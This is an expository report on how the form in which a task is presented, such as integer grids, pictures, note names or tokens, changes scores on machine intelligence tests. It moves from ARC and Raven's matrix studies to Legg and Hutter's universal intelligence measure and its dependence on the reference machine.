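# How the encoding of a task changes the score on machine intelligence tests

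## Task, encoding and score

Tests of machine intelligence give a computer system problems and score its answers. The problems may be exam questions, programming jobs, or small visual puzzles that most people find easy. Each problem has to be presented in a concrete form, such as typed text, the pixels of an image, a sound recording, or a table of numbers. Most problems can take more than one of these forms. A chess position can be given as a photograph of the board or as a line of letters and digits, and the best move is the same either way.

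The score on a task may change when the same task is encoded differently. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave a language model the first level of a simple maze game as a 64-by-64 table of integers, and the model made 200 to 300 moves without finishing. With a picture of the same board, it needed 12 to 24 moves. Banwait ran the comparison only once, so it illustrates the effect but is weak evidence of its usual size.

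This report distinguishes the *task*, which is the abstract problem, from its *encoding*, which is the form in which the problem is presented. The *modality* is the broad kind of signal the encoding uses, such as vision, text or sound. The *test taker* can be a model, a model with tools, a person or an animal. The *interface* is everything between the task and the test taker, including the input encoding, the form of the answer, and the resolution and timing of both.

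The division follows *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013). Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted a test that could serve people, animals and machines, so they proposed keeping the task exactly the same and fitting the interface to each test taker. They show one exercise from an earlier prototype in two versions, a raw string of characters and a graphical display. Both carry the same information, and a computer can easily convert one into the other, but people would typically score much better with the graphics. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo consider an interface fair if it neither adds nor hides information about the task.

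A tester observes a test taker's score on a task presented through a particular interface, S(test taker, task, interface). People usually leave out the interface and talk about the score as S(test taker, task). That is harmless if the interface makes no difference, but someone has to check whether it does.

### A grid puzzle in three encodings

Take a puzzle on a grid of five rows and five columns, in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a widely used set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. One before-and-after pair might look like this:

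```
before          after
⬛🟥⬛⬛⬛      ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛🟥⬛⬛⬛      ⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛🟥⬛⬛⬛      ⬛🟥⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛      ⬛🟥⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛🟦🟦⬛      ⬛🟥🟦🟦⬛
```

Most people see at once that a red bar has dropped to the floor while a blue bar stayed put. Integers can carry the same pair, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

```
before          after
0 2 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0
0 2 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0
0 2 0 0 0       0 2 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0       0 2 0 0 0
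0 0 1 1 0       0 2 1 1 0
```

The integers specify every cell exactly, which is the usual argument for text. Models identify individual cells less reliably in pictures. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that images convey a grid's overall layout well, but that a model looking at a 20-by-20 grid often confuses a cell, such as the one at (5,7), with its neighbors.

What the integers lose is the vertical direction. Digits in rows still look like a grid to a human reader, but a language model takes in text as a single sequence, so the "before" grid is closer to this:

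```
0200002000020000000000110
```

The two blue cells are adjacent, at places 23 and 24, but the three red cells, which touch in the picture, are at places 2, 7 and 12. In a grid of width *w*, horizontal neighbours are one place apart and vertical neighbours are *w* places apart (*w* + 1 if a line break ends each row). On a board 64 cells wide, like the one in Banwait's game, 63 cells separate a cell from the one directly beneath it. Writing the grid out column by column puts the red cells next to each other, at places 6, 7 and 8, but separates the blue cells, which are then at places 15 and 20.

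Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, measured how much a grid's orientation mattered to GPT-4, then a state-of-the-art model. They took puzzles with horizontal or vertical bars and rotated each by 90 degrees. Reading a rotated grid by rows is nearly the same as reading the original by columns, so this is close to a pure change of encoding. On the Fill puzzles, GPT-4 solved 46 of 50 with horizontal bars and 1 of 50 with vertical ones. Its score fell from 32 to 0 on Pile and from 12 to 0 on Move. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these figures are out of date. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) supplied transposed and rotated copies of each grid so that a model could read along both directions, and performance improved dramatically.

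A third encoding lists the objects:

```
grid: 5 x 5, black background
red object: 1 wide, 3 tall, top at row 1, column 2
blue object: 2 wide, 1 tall, left end at row 5, column 3
```

Now only the row number for the top of the red object changes, from 1 to 3. With similar lists, GPT-4 solved 48 horizontal and 49 vertical Fill puzzles, so the gap between orientations nearly disappeared.

However, the list already treats the three red cells as one object, and deciding how to group cells can be part of solving puzzles like these. Xu and colleagues generated the lists with a separate puzzle-solving program, ARGA, using whichever grouping ARGA rated best for reaching the solution. They acknowledge that the test taker was then ARGA plus the model, not the model alone. By Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's criterion, such a list risks adding information. It can also lose information. Without its first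 line, the list above would not show where the floor is.

### A melody in three encodings

The same choices apply to sound. A melody might have four notes, C, E, G and the C above, each half a second long. A microphone records it as a *waveform*, a series of air pressure measurements. At the compact disc rate of 44,100 measurements a second, the melody becomes 88,200 numbers.

A *spectrogram* is a picture that a program computes from the waveform by cutting the recording into short slices and measuring the energy at each frequency in each slice. Time runs from left to right, frequency from bottom to top, and brightness shows energy. The four notes appear as four horizontal streaks, each higher than the last, with fainter streaks above them for the instrument's overtones. *Note names* reduce the recording to C4 E4 G4 C5, where the digit gives the octave, plus a duration for each note.

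Suppose the task is to decide whether a second melody, D4 F♯4 A4 D5, is the same tune starting higher up. With note names, one can count the semitones between successive notes. The intervals are four, three and five in both melodies, so the tune is the same. In a spectrogram with a logarithmic frequency scale, the two melodies have the same shape at different heights. The waveform also contains the answer, but no one would find it by reading 88,200 numbers.

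The best encoding depends on the task. A waveform contains the evidence needed to tell whether a singer was slightly flat or whether an instrument was a piano or a violin, but note names omit it, so a test that uses note names cannot include these questions. *Artificial Musical Intelligence* (Liebman and Stone, 2020), a survey of the field, calls such symbolic formats the simplest to analyse and observes that the type of input almost always has a dramatic effect on which tasks are possible and how complex they are.

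Recordings also make it easier to notice parts of an interface that are easy to miss in a printed puzzle. One is *resolution*, how finely the encoding divides the signal in time, frequency, amplitude or space. Another is timing. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of adding two numbers below ten, which a tester might write as simple strokes. After deciding how to write the numbers, the tester must also choose an *exposure time*, how long they stay visible, and a *working time*, how long the test taker has to respond. Any fixed choice of these times excludes some test takers.

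### What a language model receives

Before a language model processes any text, a program cuts it into *tokens* and replaces each with a number, so the model does not receive a test in quite the form its designer chose. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* explains that a token can be as short as one character or as long as a word, and that spaces and capitals affect the tokens. The word "red" in the middle of a sentence, "Red" in the same place, and "Red" at the start of a sentence are three different tokens with unrelated numbers.

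Depending on the tokeniser, a model could receive the grid row 02000 as five tokens, one per cell, or as fewer tokens that each cover several cells. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* formats its puzzles so that each cell becomes exactly one token. Without that precaution, two models with different tokenisers can receive different encodings of the same file.

Images go through a similar step. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send pictures to its Claude models, gives the arithmetic. The model processes an image in square *patches*, 28 pixels on a side, and the number of patches is

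⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Draw the five-by-five puzzle with cells 40 pixels wide, and the picture measures 200 by 200 pixels. Since 200 / 28 is a little over 7, it takes 8 × 8 = 64 patches to cover 25 cells, and the edges do not line up. The second patch in the top row holds the last 12 pixel columns of the first cell and the first 16 of the second. With cells 28 pixels wide, each cell would fill exactly one patch, but the picture would then be only 140 pixels across, and Anthropic warns of mistakes on images under 200.

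According to OpenAI's guide to image inputs, GPT-6 Astra instead divides the same drawing into 32-pixel patches, which makes 49 patches for the 200-pixel version. OpenAI and Anthropic also both shrink pictures that exceed certain limits. The newer Claude models, for example, reduce an image of 3840 by 2160 pixels to 2576 by 1449. This can remove fine detail without the test's designer noticing. The models also do some things poorly even with a clean image. OpenAI lists precise spatial location among its models' weaknesses and gives reading a chess position as the example, so the photograph of the chessboard and the line of letters are far from interchangeable.

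When the test is a game of many moves, the interface has another layer, the *harness*, which is the software that passes each new observation to the model, keeps or drops earlier ones, and returns the model's actions to the game.

### People depend on the encoding too

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) print one ARC puzzle both as coloured squares and as bracketed lists of integers, and remark that the second version is far harder for people. They give no measurement of this, but it is easy to believe when the red bar in the picture appears in the lists as a single line of digits.

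Psychologists have studied the effect of encoding under controlled conditions for decades. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, use the term *representational effect* for the way two presentations with the same formal structure can lead to dramatically different behaviour. Their first example is multiplication, where 73 × 27 is easier to compute than LXXIII × XXVII although the numbers are the same.

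The main example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving three disks of different sizes between three poles under a few rules. The disks can stand in 27 arrangements, and the rules determine which arrangements can follow each one. When the disks sit on poles, the solver cannot take one from under another, so the poles physically enforce one of the rules. If the disks are laid out loose, the abstract puzzle is the same, but the solver has to memorise that rule and obey it.

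Sometimes a new presentation replaces the whole way of thinking. In one game, two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Played aloud, it demands constant arithmetic. Now write the numbers in a square:

```
8 1 6
3 5 7
4 9 2
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do, so the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, ran experiments on noughts and crosses and formally identical games. He found that different representations led people to use different strategies, and that these strategies largely determined how they played.

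The way people enter their answers also matters. *Thinking With a Mouse* describes an experiment in which people solved a disguised Tower of Hanoi either by moving objects directly or with paper and pencil. Moving the objects directly took half as long.

### Locked-in patients

The human cases with the most at stake come from neurology. People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious, but a brainstem injury has cut the pathways that control their muscles, so an examiner who waits for speech or a gesture sees no response.

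*Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* (Vanhaudenhuyse, Charland-Verville and colleagues, 2018) describes a man whose brain was injured in a car accident in 1992. Six weeks later, a nurse reported that he had moved his right hand on command, but the doctors kept their diagnosis, which amounted to a permanent vegetative state. Twenty years later, his roommate's family had the impression that he was conscious, and his nursing home's doctor asked for a new examination.

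The neurologists assessed him seven times in one week, and every time he followed simple commands such as closing his eyes. They tried having him answer with a buzzer, a raised thumb, or by pointing at cards, but looking at YES and NO cards arranged vertically worked best. Using cards, he correctly indicated his own name and his roommate's. A scan showed that his brain's overall metabolism was 99.6% of that of healthy people, and the team changed the diagnosis to incomplete locked-in syndrome.

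Even then the channel was unreliable, and he communicated accurately in only two of the seven sessions. He also failed questions about his age and the date. Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues point out that a man who has had no way to read a calendar for 20 years could fail such questions without any cognitive impairment.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo open their paper with similar cases. Doctors thought Kate Allatt was in a vegetative state until someone realised she could spell out words by blinking. Scott Routley answered yes-or-no questions by imagining things while a scanner recorded his brain activity. Both could understand questions but had difficulty communicating their answers.

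A lack of response sometimes reflects a lack of ability. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, a 2025 case series, describes patients in the last stage of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. When they could no longer signal even with their eyes, their doctors assumed they were completely locked in, meaning conscious but fully paralysed. The investigators concluded that they had a disorder of consciousness instead.

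An examiner waiting for a spoken answer would have given all these patients a zero, for opposite reasons. GPT-4's score of one out of 50 on the upright bar puzzles is open to the same two readings. Perhaps the model could do the puzzle but the line of text got in the way. In that case the higher score is more accurate, and a tester should look for the interface that best suits each test taker, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose. Or perhaps the puzzle is partly meant to test whether the model can find a bar in any orientation, and the low score is correct. Neither score alone shows which reading is right, so when a score changes with the encoding, it is unclear what the test measured.

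## Why most tests use one encoding and do not examine it

Testers seldom face this question because they seldom present the same task in a second encoding. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) call the choice of resolution and representation a major issue in artificial intelligence, and remark that most of the machine intelligence tests they reviewed neglected it. Their review covers the Turing test (in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation), robot football, game-playing contests and IQ tests. They do not list which tests neglected the issue, so their remark is an expert opinion that needs checking against individual cases.

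### What the machines received

Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, one of the first programs to attempt questions from an intelligence test, and described it in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (1964). The questions ask "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" Students saw the figures as line drawings, but ANALOGY received them as coordinates. A dot near the top of a figure became (DOT (0.4 . 0.8)), and a triangle became a list of its corners, with a zero between each pair to show that the side was straight.

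Evans says these descriptions were "hand-made", but that a fairly simple program could have produced them from a scanner. The descriptions also listed the dot and the triangle as separate items. This gave the program little help, because the two did not touch and ANALOGY could already separate some overlapping shapes. Evans estimated that ANALOGY, working from coordinates, could solve 15 to 20 questions on a 30-question test. The median student, a teenager looking at pictures, solved 17 to 20, depending on the school year.

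Researchers later wrote programs to solve Raven's Progressive Matrices, a family of intelligence tests in which the test taker sees a pattern of geometric figures with one piece missing and chooses the piece that completes it from several candidates. Carpenter, Just and Shell built two programs for the advanced version in 1990 and gave them symbolic descriptions of the cells, such as a diamond and a dark vertical line. They wrote these descriptions by asking a separate group of people to describe each cell without trying to solve the problem, then coding the most common answers.

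*A computational model for solving problems from the Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Kunda, McGreggor and Goel, 2013) compares the programs that followed. Two other teams redrew the problems by hand as computer graphics. Kunda and colleagues scanned the printed booklet, straightened the scans, cut them into cells, and had their own program compare the pixels.

| Program | What it received | Problems tried | Solved |
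|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Just and Shell, better version | Hand-coded descriptions | 34 of 48 (advanced test) | 32 |
| Lovett, Forbus and Usher | Shapes redrawn in PowerPoint | 48 of 60 (standard test) | 44 |
| Cirillo and Ström | Shapes redrawn as vector graphics | 36 of 60 (standard test) | 28 |
| Kunda and colleagues | Scans of the booklet | 60 of 60 (standard test) | 33 to 38 |

The programs did not all attempt the same problems, so the last column is not good evidence that scans are a handicap. As far as Kunda and colleagues could tell, no program that reasoned from descriptions had tried Set A of the standard test, the twelve problems people find easiest. Many of these problems show a patterned area with a piece cut out, and a texture is hard to describe as a list of shapes. The pixel program solved 11 or 12 of the problems in Set A.

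It solved only one of the twelve problems in Set D, where several shapes in one cell can follow different rules. People with similar total scores usually solve six or seven, and Cirillo and Ström's program solved ten. Kunda and colleagues think that program did better partly because its redrawn problems came with the shapes already separated. The encoding therefore affected which problems a program attempted as well as which it got right.

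The program in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) took typed text as input. It was about 960 lines long and averaged 96 over twelve IQ tests on which the average person scores about 100. Sanghi and Dowe had to reformat most of the questions first, for example by entering a puzzle printed as "wi..nt" as "2-wi-nt". The program could not take picture questions, and they worried that describing the pictures in symbols would do too much of the program's work. They instead credited it with the expected score from guessing on those questions, such as a quarter of a mark when there were four options. Its reported IQ therefore includes marks for questions it never received.

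Hernández-Orallo's own C-test, from 1998, also used a single encoding. It asks for the next letter in a series such as a, d, g, j. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, explain that the difficulty of each item is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates the series. The items run from 7, just above what the designers found trivial, to 14, the hardest they thought suitable for people. In theory, a different encoding changes this number by at most a constant, but a person who never learned the alphabet would do much better with 1, 4, 7, 10. The designers varied the complexity carefully but used letters throughout. Sanghi and Dowe's small program later scored slightly better than people.

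ARC has had two encodings from the start. Chollet released the puzzles as files of integers, along with a web page that shows them as coloured squares, so programs usually get the integers and people get the colours. The prototype test in Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's 2013 paper also gave people and programs different interfaces. People did not clearly beat the programs, but because each group saw only its own interface, the result does not show how much the interfaces mattered.

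Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were right about the tests, but several of the people who adapted tests for machines thought hard about the input. Evans printed a sample of his input, and Sanghi and Dowe explained their reformatting. However, they did not run the same problems in a second encoding and compare the scores.

One early exception is *Reasoning on the Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices Test with Iconic Visual Representations* (Kunda, McGreggor and Goel, 2012), in which two programs attempted all 48 advanced problems, once with greyscale scans and once with the scans reduced to pure black and white. A person would hardly notice this change, but it reduced the number of problems one program solved from 31 to 25 and raised the other's from 17 to 18.

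### Why testers settle on one form

Much of the habit of using one encoding comes from tests for people. Psychologists can print a single booklet because nearly everyone who takes it can see the page and mark an answer. When someone cannot, psychologists change the form, for example by reading the questions aloud to a blind person. Even among people who can see the page, the form makes some difference. Kunda and colleagues note that people with autism often score much higher on Raven's matrices than on the Wechsler scales, an IQ test that includes many verbal questions.

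This explains why the first machine tests used one encoding, but it is a poor reason to continue. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that IQ tests rely on many assumptions that nobody can make about a machine. Machines differ from one another far more than people do, and there is no average machine whose senses a designer could build a test around.

Some designers leave perception out on principle, because they want to measure reasoning. Carpenter, Just and Shell defended their hand-coded input by pointing out that scores on Raven's matrices correlate highly with scores on tests that have no pictures, and that the people they studied had no trouble seeing the squares and lines. The hard part was working out which figure in one cell corresponded to which in the next, and their programs had to do that too.

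This is a good argument for a model of how students differ from one another. It is weaker for a test of machines, because it relies on everyone finding the figures easy to see. It also assumes that a tester can remove perception from the task completely. The results on Set D suggest otherwise, since whoever writes the description decides what counts as a separate shape. A designer can still test reasoning from descriptions, provided they label the score as such and nobody compares it with the scores of people who worked from the pictures.

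The remaining reasons are practical. A benchmark usually comes in one file format, and most users give their model whatever is in the file. When the file contains a grid of integers, they do this mostly out of inertia, since a short program can draw the grid as a picture, though its author must still choose the colours and the cell size. Converting a scanned page or a recording into a list of objects takes considerable work and judgement.

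Extra encodings also cost money, which is a good reason to test them on only a sample of the puzzles, but not to skip them altogether. Running ten models on 400 puzzles takes 4,000 attempts, and giving every puzzle in three encodings would take 12,000. If the tester gave all 400 puzzles in one encoding and only 40 of them in the other two, that would add 800 attempts, or a fifth more. Forty puzzles would easily be enough to detect a gap as wide as GPT-4's between horizontal and vertical bars, but not a difference of a few percentage points. The labour of making the extra versions and checking that they pose the same problem may well cost more than the computing.

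Another reason is that leaderboards rank systems by a single number. A second encoding gives each system a second score, and the two scores may rank the systems differently. The 2012 paper by Kunda and colleagues shows what can happen when researchers reduce such results to one number. Its main table lists the better program as solving 38 of 48 problems, counting every problem it solved with either kind of scan under any of three strategies. The best single combination of scan and strategy solved 24. The paper reports both figures, but it uses the pooled results to place the program at the 75th percentile of adults on the harder part of the test, and those adults took the test once. A leaderboard could avoid this problem by listing a separate score for each encoding.

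### The case for a fixed encoding

The history of Raven's matrices shows why it helps to fix a test's encoding. Each team prepared its own input, so nobody can say how much of the differences in the table above comes from the programs. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, a 2017 survey of about thirty programs by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, found the same problem more widely, because many intelligence tests are not public and researchers wrote their own versions of the problems. If a test is published as one file, another laboratory can at least repeat it.

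Small choices in preparing a problem can also decide the answer. Kunda and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem in which the second figure could equally be the first one turned by 90 degrees or its mirror image. They drew the second figure twice in PowerPoint, once by rotating the first and once by reflecting it. To a person the two drawings look the same. After conversion to pixels, their program measured the match on a scale from 0 to 1:

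| How they drew the second figure | Match with a rotation | Match with a reflection |
|---|---|---|
| By rotating the first | 0.884 | 0.881 |
| By reflecting the first | 0.818 | 0.825 |

The program picks the better match, so it inferred a rotation from one drawing and a reflection from the other, and only one of these led it to the correct answer. Kunda and colleagues add that someone who knows how a program works may unintentionally redraw the problems to suit it. They mention that Lovett, Forbus and Usher replaced a dotted line with a grey one "for simplicity", a change that would hardly affect a person but could affect a program.

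An entrant who controls the encoding can try several and submit the best score. A fixed encoding prevents this, but developers can still build a system around the fixed format. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo criticise earlier attempts to use IQ tests as benchmarks because only systems specialised to the interface and the choice of symbols could take part.

A repeatable score can still be misleading. If a model fails because of the encoding, it may fail the same way every time. The sensible course is for the tester to fix one encoding for the ranking, publish it in full, and run a sample of the problems in other encodings. Entrants then can't choose the encoding, and the sample still shows whether the encoding affects the score.

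### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommended that testers adopt a general protocol for inputs and outputs and explore different presentations of the problems. Testers have followed the first recommendation much more than the second. ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of ARC puzzles released in 2025, kept the integer files, and its leaderboard gives each system one score for the set.

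Designers of tests that start from mathematics face the same choice. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues present a test in the tradition of the C-test and describe it as "human-agnostic". Mathematics can free the problems from human culture, but the designer must still choose symbols to write them in.

Unlike most well-known benchmarks, MMMU-Pro tests models on two encodings of the same question. It is a set of university-level questions with pictures that appeared in 2024, and developers still quoted it in 2025. Models see each question as text with separate images, and also as a single screenshot or photograph that includes the text. The leaderboard shows a score for each version and ranks models by the average.

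Comparisons of encodings tend to come from outside researchers who present an existing set of puzzles in a new form, as Banwait did with the maze game and *Think Visually, Reason Textually* did with ARC. They publish their results in separate papers, which readers of the official leaderboard are unlikely to see.

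## Whether theory supplies a neutral encoding

Testers who have to defend their choice of encoding would like a better reason than habit. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that a test meant for any kind of test taker should be based on computation, specifically on algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program's length does not depend on anyone's eyesight or knowledge of the alphabet, so a measure of intelligence based on it might not favour any encoding.

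*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes the best-known measure of this kind. The measure is the closest the field has to a definition of intelligence that applies to anything, but it also requires a choice of encoding.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this precise, they have the test taker and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the test taker replies with an action. In one example, the environment can send (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) or (hot, 0.3). The rewards replace instructions, which a dog or a simple program could not follow.

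The universal intelligence of a test taker π is

```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)     summed over every environment μ in E
```

- π is the test taker, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
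- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on a chosen universal computer, the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the sum.

Each extra bit of program halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favour short programs because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. When an intelligence test shows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

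The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one environment, it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. It scores lower than a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes Υ as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real systems directly. More practical proposals, such as the anytime test, came later. But a tester could still use the definition to decide which encoding to aim for.

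### Where the encoding enters

An environment in this framework combines a task with its interface. Observations are symbols from a finite set, and the formula has no separate term for the underlying task. The maze game from Banwait's comparison is therefore one environment when the observations are tables of integers and a different one when they are pictures.

Since E contains every computable environment, it contains the maze in both encodings and in every other encoding that a program can generate. The measure averages over these encodings with very unequal weights. If the shortest program for the picture version is the program for the integer version plus a 30-bit drawing routine, the picture version gets about a billionth of the integer version's weight. On a reference machine with built-in drawing commands, the picture version might have the shorter program and therefore the greater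 weight.

The reference machine therefore determines how much each encoding counts. But Kolmogorov complexity applies to binary strings, so someone must first make a smaller choice of how to write each environment as a string. Legg and Hutter number the computable environments and write each number in binary. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that, in general, defining the complexity of any other mathematical object requires a fixed, canonical way to encode it as a binary string.

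### The invariance theorem

The standard reply is that the choice of reference machine hardly matters. For any two universal machines U₁ and U₂ there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

```
K₁(x) − c  ≤  K₂(x)  ≤  K₁(x) + c
```

This is the *invariance theorem*, and the proof is short. Because U₂ is universal, some program *q* makes it imitate U₁. Putting *q* in front of the shortest program for *x* on U₁ gives a program that produces *x* on U₂. Switching machines therefore lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of *q*, which is the same for every *x*. The same argument works in the other direction, and *c* is the larger of the two lengths. Programmers do something similar when they install a Python interpreter once on a machine that can't run Python directly, then use it for every Python program.

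This seems to be what a tester needs. If *x* takes a million bits to describe, a disagreement of a few hundred bits between machines is trivial. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) therefore chooses one universal machine and keeps it fixed.

For some purposes, this dependence on the choice of machine is acceptable. A predictor that weights hypotheses by 2^(−K), as in Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and changing the machine shifts that limit only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, conclude that prediction and compression work with any choice of machine.

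### Why a constant is enough to change the ranking

Complexity is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so adding 20 bits to K(μ) divides the weight of μ by 2²⁰, or about a million. Twenty bits is too little to store three letters of ordinary text, and an interpreter for a real programming language is far longer. The theorem allows a change of machine to add 20 bits to one environment's complexity and remove 20 from another's, which changes their relative weight by a factor of about a trillion. A constant matters most for short programs, which also dominate the sum.

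To illustrate the consequence with an invented example, suppose two test takers face the same maze, encoded once as text and once as a picture. The Reader's expected reward is 0.9 on the text and 0.2 on the picture, while the Viewer's is 0.3 on the text and 0.8 on the picture. On machine A, the shortest program is 5 bits long for the text version and 8 bits long for the picture version. On machine B, the lengths are swapped.

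| | Weight of text version | Weight of picture version | Reader | Viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 1/32 | 1/256 | 0.0289 | 0.0125 |
| Machine B | 1/256 | 1/32 | 0.0098 | 0.0262 |

The Reader's score on machine A, for example, is 0.9/32 + 0.2/256. The Reader scores more than twice as high as the Viewer on that machine, and the Viewer scores more than twice as high as the Reader on machine B. The test takers are the same in both cases, and the length of each program differs by only three bits between the machines. If the two do equally well in all other environments, the choice of machine decides their overall ranking. Each leads by 0.6 on its better version, so the one whose better version has the shorter program ranks higher, even if that program is only one bit shorter.

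Legg and Hutter concede in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that the relative intelligence of test takers can change with the reference machine, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machines are simple. This is a reasonable guess, since the score of a test taker that does well in nearly every encoding would change little under new weights. But that reasoning doesn't apply to today's systems if they do well in some encodings and badly in others.

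If one test taker did at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, no set of positive weights could reverse their ranking. Leike and Hutter proved that no test taker has such an advantage over the full set of computable environments. When two test takers act differently at some point, they can construct an environment that gives either one the maximum reward from then on and gives the other nothing. On a finite test, though, one system can beat another in every encoding the tester tried. That result is more convincing than a lead in the average because it does not depend on how the tester weights those encodings.

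### Rigged machines

Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how far the choice of machine can distort the measure. Pick any environment, such as noughts and crosses, and build a reference machine as follows:

1. The one-bit program "1" computes noughts and crosses.
2. Any program that begins with between 1 and 20 zeros, followed by a 1, runs forever and computes nothing.
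3. Any program that begins with 21 zeros runs the rest of its bits on an ordinary universal machine.

Noughts and crosses now has a weight of one half. All the other environments together weigh less than a millionth, because each of their programs has to start with 21 zeros. Universal intelligence on this machine is therefore almost exactly half the test taker's score at noughts and crosses. The machine is still universal, and any program for the ordinary machine needs exactly 21 extra bits to run on it.

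If a test favours no environment, every test taker gets the same score. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) proves this for a finite version of the measure, in which environments never return to an earlier state and all environments with the same number of states have equal weight. Everyone's score is the average of the possible rewards, so if the rewards are 0 and 1, everyone scores 0.5. In such a collection, what has happened so far provides no information about what will happen next, so there is nothing to learn. The result is a version of the *No Free Lunch* theorem, which says that all optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems.

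The same problem arises if a tester tries to be neutral by averaging over all encodings. Suppose the tester relabels the observation symbols of a maze in every possible way, with a fresh relabelling at each move, and counts all these versions equally. Someone who knows the relabelling in a given version can reverse it. Averaged over all versions, however, every symbol is equally likely to appear whatever the state of the maze, so the test taker can learn from the rewards but not from the observations.

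Legg and Hutter answer that the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to their measure because they do not weight environments equally. This is correct, but the unequal weights then need a justification. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) offer one in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, arguing that a general bias towards simplicity lets an algorithm succeed in all interesting problem domains. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure. Even those who accept it still need to say which machine they are using to measure simplicity.

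Leike and Hutter's results are the most damaging. They concern AIXI, Hutter's theoretical test taker, which no real computer could run. AIXI uses the weights 2^(−K) as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in, updates them as evidence arrives, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. By definition, it has the highest possible universal intelligence, provided the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

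With a different machine, AIXI can do terribly. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives a very short program to an environment that permanently stops rewarding any agent that departs from some fixed pattern of behaviour. AIXI with this machine sticks to the pattern as long as the rewards are reasonably high, so it never discovers that the actual environment has no such penalty. If the pattern predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

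Three consequences follow for the intelligence measure:

- An AIXI built on one machine can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on a measure that uses another.
- For any given AIXI, some machine produces a measure on which it scores almost 0 while other test takers score almost 1. The trick is an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward.
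- For any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, some machine makes it almost the most intelligent behaviour possible.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike adds that AIXI cannot have an invariance theorem like the one that protects prediction. A predictor can correct its mistakes because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, while a test taker that has to act sees only the results of the actions it takes.

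These results show that universality alone does not rule out machines that give absurd rankings. They are not evidence that a sensible machine would give such rankings, because no tester would choose these machines by accident. A tester needs a reason beyond universality to prefer one machine, and with it one set of weights for encodings.

### Proposed remedies

Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the size of the reference machine, for instance by counting its internal states and symbols. This would exclude a machine with noughts and crosses built in if the game takes many states to describe. But counting states and symbols assumes that we describe the machine as a Turing machine, a theoretical device that reads a tape. Another formalism could rank the same machines differently by size.

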